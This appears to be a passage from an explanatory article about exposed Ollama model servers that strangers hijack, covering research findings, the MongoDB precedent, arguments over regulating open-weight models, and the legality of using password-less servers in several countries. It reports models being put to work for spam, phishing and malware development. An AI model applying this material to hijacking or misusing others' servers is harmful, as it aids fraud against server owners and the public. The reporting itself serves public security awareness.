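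SentinelLABS wants laboratories to monitor models after release, handle reports of vulnerabilities and coordinate responses to misuse. The requests are sensible, but a laboratory can't see what people type into private copies of its models. It would have to rely on outside evidence, such as logs from decoy servers or altered versions of the models on Hugging Face.

Ollama, rather than Meta or Alibaba, is the "upstream" company that can do the most to prevent hijacking. A safer default would reach new users immediately but take much longer to reach existing ones, judging by the servers LeakIX found with a flaw from 2024.

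Bernadett-Shapiro also warns that if one country tightens its rules, activity will move to another. That may be true of people who want to run uncensored models. It is much less likely for a small company that left a port open by mistake, because it would have no reason to move its server abroad after a warning.

### Ordinary misconfiguration or a reason for new rules

According to TechInformed, SentinelLABS and Censys attribute the risk to thousands of owners making the same choices about exposure. They don't claim to have found a new software flaw. The standard advice, as for any server on the internet, is to require a login, separate the server from the rest of the network, monitor it and give it no more access than it needs.

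LeakIX compares Ollama to databases that once shipped without a login. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 open MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. MongoDB's developers eventually changed the defaults, and Redis and Elasticsearch also became safer after many break-ins. The best reason to treat open model servers the same way is that closing the port stops strangers from hijacking any model. Open weights aren't the cause, since an unprotected gateway to a commercial model has the same problem.

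LeakIX expects incidents to grow until they force Ollama to act, but the pressure that changed MongoDB may never build up. A company notices and complains when its database vanishes, while an owner whose model writes text for a stranger may lose only some electricity. Anyone the text harms is unlikely to know that Ollama was involved.

The best argument for new rules is that a developer can't undo the release of an open-weight model. A company that runs its own model can add a safeguard after discovering a problem, but an open-weight developer has to get the important decisions right before release. Closing every port also wouldn't stop people from misusing models on their own machines. Bernadett-Shapiro reports 1,385 hosts explicitly configured for writing malware, developing exploits or other offensive security work. Some appeared to run legitimate research tools, which he says are practically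 impossible to tell apart from criminal ones without more context.

That is a serious argument about open-weight models, but it has little to do with hijacking. Restricting future releases would not change today's open servers, whose models already write adequate spam. Bernadett-Shapiro also opposes restrictions, comparing them to the failed attempts to control strong encryption. He expects Qwen to become the default if the United States withdraws from open models. Better default settings and direct warnings to owners would do more to address the problem reported in January, with far fewer drawbacks.

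### Using a server that has no password

The lack of a password doesn't give people permission to use a server, but whether using it is a crime depends on the country. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers access that a person knows to be unauthorised, even if they didn't have to get past a password. US federal law prohibits intentional access "without authorization". In 2022 a federal appeals court found, in a dispute between hiQ and LinkedIn, that this ban probably doesn't cover public websites, and a defendant could argue that an open model server is similar.

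European Union law requires member states to criminalise illegal access when the intruder infringes a security measure, though they may go further. Germany's main illegal-access offence covers only data with special protection against access, so someone who only sends prompts to an open server there might not commit it. Deleting or altering the owner's models could still be a separate offence. Sysdig's statement that taking computing power this way is illegal is therefore more clearly true in Britain than in Germany. Using the output for phishing is a crime in all these countries, regardless of whose computer produced it.

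If a stranger may have reached personal data through an open server, EU data protection law can require the organisation running it to notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning about the breach. Regulators may not know who has this duty, because outsiders often can't tell who runs an open server. The hosting company could identify the customer, but it might not know what the server is for.
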